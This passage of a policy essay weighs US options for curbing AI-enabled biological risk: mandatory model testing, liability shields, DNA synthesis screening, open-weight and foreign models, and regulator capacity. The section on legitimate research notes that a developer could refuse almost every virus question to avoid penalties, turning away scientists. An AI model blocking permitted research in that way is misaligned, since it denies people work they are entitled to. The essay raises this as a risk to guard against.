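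RAND therefore argues that no single safeguard is enough, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* also reports this view. DNA screening gives some protection when a downloaded model has no working safeguards, and AI safeguards give some when an attacker doesn't need to order DNA.

### Proposals for AI developers

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making CAISI testing and audits mandatory. A legal duty would stop a developer from withholding a model from testers whenever testing became inconvenient. But Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails a test. If officials could only report the failure, the company could still release the model, as it can now.

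SecureBio proposed in August that the government start by requiring an independent evaluation of the biological abilities of any model a federal agency buys or deploys. A developer that submitted its models for testing and dealt with the risks testers found would receive some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants common tests, so that scores are comparable across models, and a national standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default.

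This is a modest use of federal power, and even Ball accepts that procurement rules could exclude models below a set standard. The protection from lawsuits is riskier. If an evaluator missed a flaw and someone exploited it in an attack, the victims might be unable to sue the developer because it had passed the test. Congress could limit the protection to risks that the developer had disclosed and fixed.

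Virginia is considering voluntary outside reviews. A 2026 law required a state commission to study whether expert bodies could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval. A company with weak biological safeguards could choose not to apply.

Harvard's Belfer Center published a broader plan the same month, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). It makes recommendations on general-purpose models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools and DNA synthesis, and on detecting an outbreak, tracing an attacker and keeping society working during a biological emergency. The title refers to the idea that an attack is less tempting if the country can withstand it. This approach doesn't depend on catching every dangerous request, although vaccines and disease monitoring can't do much for the first people infected.

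Specialised biological models need separate treatment. In a 2024 article in *Science*, the law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed mandatory pre-release evaluation of high-risk biological models, meaning those trained with very large amounts of computing or on especially sensitive biological data. The data criterion matters because even a fairly small model can become dangerous if it is trained on such data.

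Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement five months after the article appeared. The new state laws also do not cover most specialised tools. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments, but they show how much the tools have advanced, and evaluation is still voluntary.

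### Is the evidence too thin?

Ball objected that advocates of regulation kept citing one another's unsupported claims. He also pointed to a RAND study that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without an LLM. Newer models do much better on written biology tests, but the Hong trial still found no significant benefit in the laboratory. Someone who wants firm proof before Congress acts can reasonably say it doesn't exist yet.

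Automation is also changing laboratory work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a common protein. The cost of the ingredients fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, so this is far from a novice making a virus. But if automation keeps improving, a lack of laboratory skill will hold fewer people back. Ball himself wanted strong security at cloud laboratories because AI was starting to automate experiments.

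The best reply to Ball's objection is that compulsory testing would produce the missing evidence. Ball himself complained that Anthropic wouldn't publish research it had on biological risk, and an outside tester with a legal right of access could check such research. The evidence required should depend on how disruptive the power is. A week of testing is a small burden on a developer, so plausible concern is enough to justify it. An order to withdraw a model could hurt millions of users and should need much stronger evidence, as it does under Article 93 of the EU AI Act.

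### Would the rules favour large companies?

A company with billions in revenue can pay for audits, lawyers and a compliance department more easily than a start-up can, and it may also help write the rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation, among the risks in DNA screening policy. The same risk is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's support for mandatory testing.

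Supporters can answer that weak rules also favour some companies. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from a think-tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory screening would give compliant companies an advantage and shut careless ones out of the largest market. Under weak rules, an AI developer that spends heavily on biology filters could similarly lose customers to a rival that blocks less.

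The three state laws mostly spare small companies by setting a revenue threshold, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. A better approach would base the duty on what a model can do and have the government pay for a small developer's first evaluation. That would remove much of the cost without exempting the model.

### What about open-weight and foreign models?

Ball's hardest argument to answer is that rules for leading developers work only for a while, because others soon build similar models more cheaply, outside the regulator's reach. He thought enforcing standards on everyone would take something like China's national internet controls. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, China's AI industry relies more on open models, and the country has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

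American law could still require testing before an American company publishes a model's weights. After that, safeguards can't make much difference. Foreign companies that want American customers could face the same rule. Hopkins expects DNA screening to spread this way, through market access and without a treaty. This approach would work less well for a free model that anyone can download from a foreign website.

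For those models, regulation mainly gives governments time to prepare. If leading American developers keep a dangerous ability behind strong safeguards, the public may have a year or two before an open model matches it. Governments can use that time to improve DNA screening and stockpile treatments. ChinaTalk suggests that Washington and Beijing discuss DNA screening in their AI talks, because screening is fairly easy to verify and neither side would have to slow its AI industry.

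Complete coverage is unlikely even there. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy would be essential if as many as one in five suppliers didn't screen.

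### Would legitimate research suffer?

Scientists have recent reasons to worry about badly written rules. A federal policy on risky pathogen research drew mixed reviews in August. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the new DNA policy but expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety staff.

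AI rules could do more damage if regulators punished only dangerous answers. A developer could then protect itself by refusing almost every question about viruses, and the scientists it turned away would have no say. Regulators could prevent this by also limiting how many harmless questions a filter blocks. BioTIER already measures both kinds of error, so regulators wouldn't have to develop a way to test for them from scratch.

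Strict oversight doesn't always lead to refusal. In 2024, the select agent programme received two requests for experiments risky enough to need special permission and approved both. Still, applicants who wait years to register might say that a slow approval is little better than a refusal. A law on trusted access should therefore set a deadline for decisions and let rejected scientists appeal to someone outside the company.

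### Do officials know enough?

The government's record on DNA screening supports the sceptics. In October, a new standard required companies to catch sequences by what they do, as well as by their resemblance to known threats. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that officials still hadn't issued the promised guidance eleven days before the standard took effect. The White House replaced the whole framework the next month. NIST now has to write standards and test suppliers, but its duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

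CAISI would have the same problem on a larger scale. It couldn't inspect every leading developer's biological safeguards on $10 million a year, and a rushed evaluation could give the public false confidence. Congress would need to provide the money and staff before making testing compulsory, or developers would wait in a queue like the one for new laboratory registrations.

But a lack of expertise isn't permanent. Despite a lapse in government funding, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking 19 business days on average and meeting its 30-day target for 88% of them (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). Its agencies have had more than 20 years to train inspectors, and laboratories can't turn those inspectors away.

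Compulsory fees on developers could fund a similar body, as fees on nuclear operators fund most of the US nuclear regulator's budget. If Congress set the fees by law, no company could withhold them after a bad report. The new body would still have to compete with developers for scarce specialists, so it might begin with the handful of models that pose the greatest biological risk.
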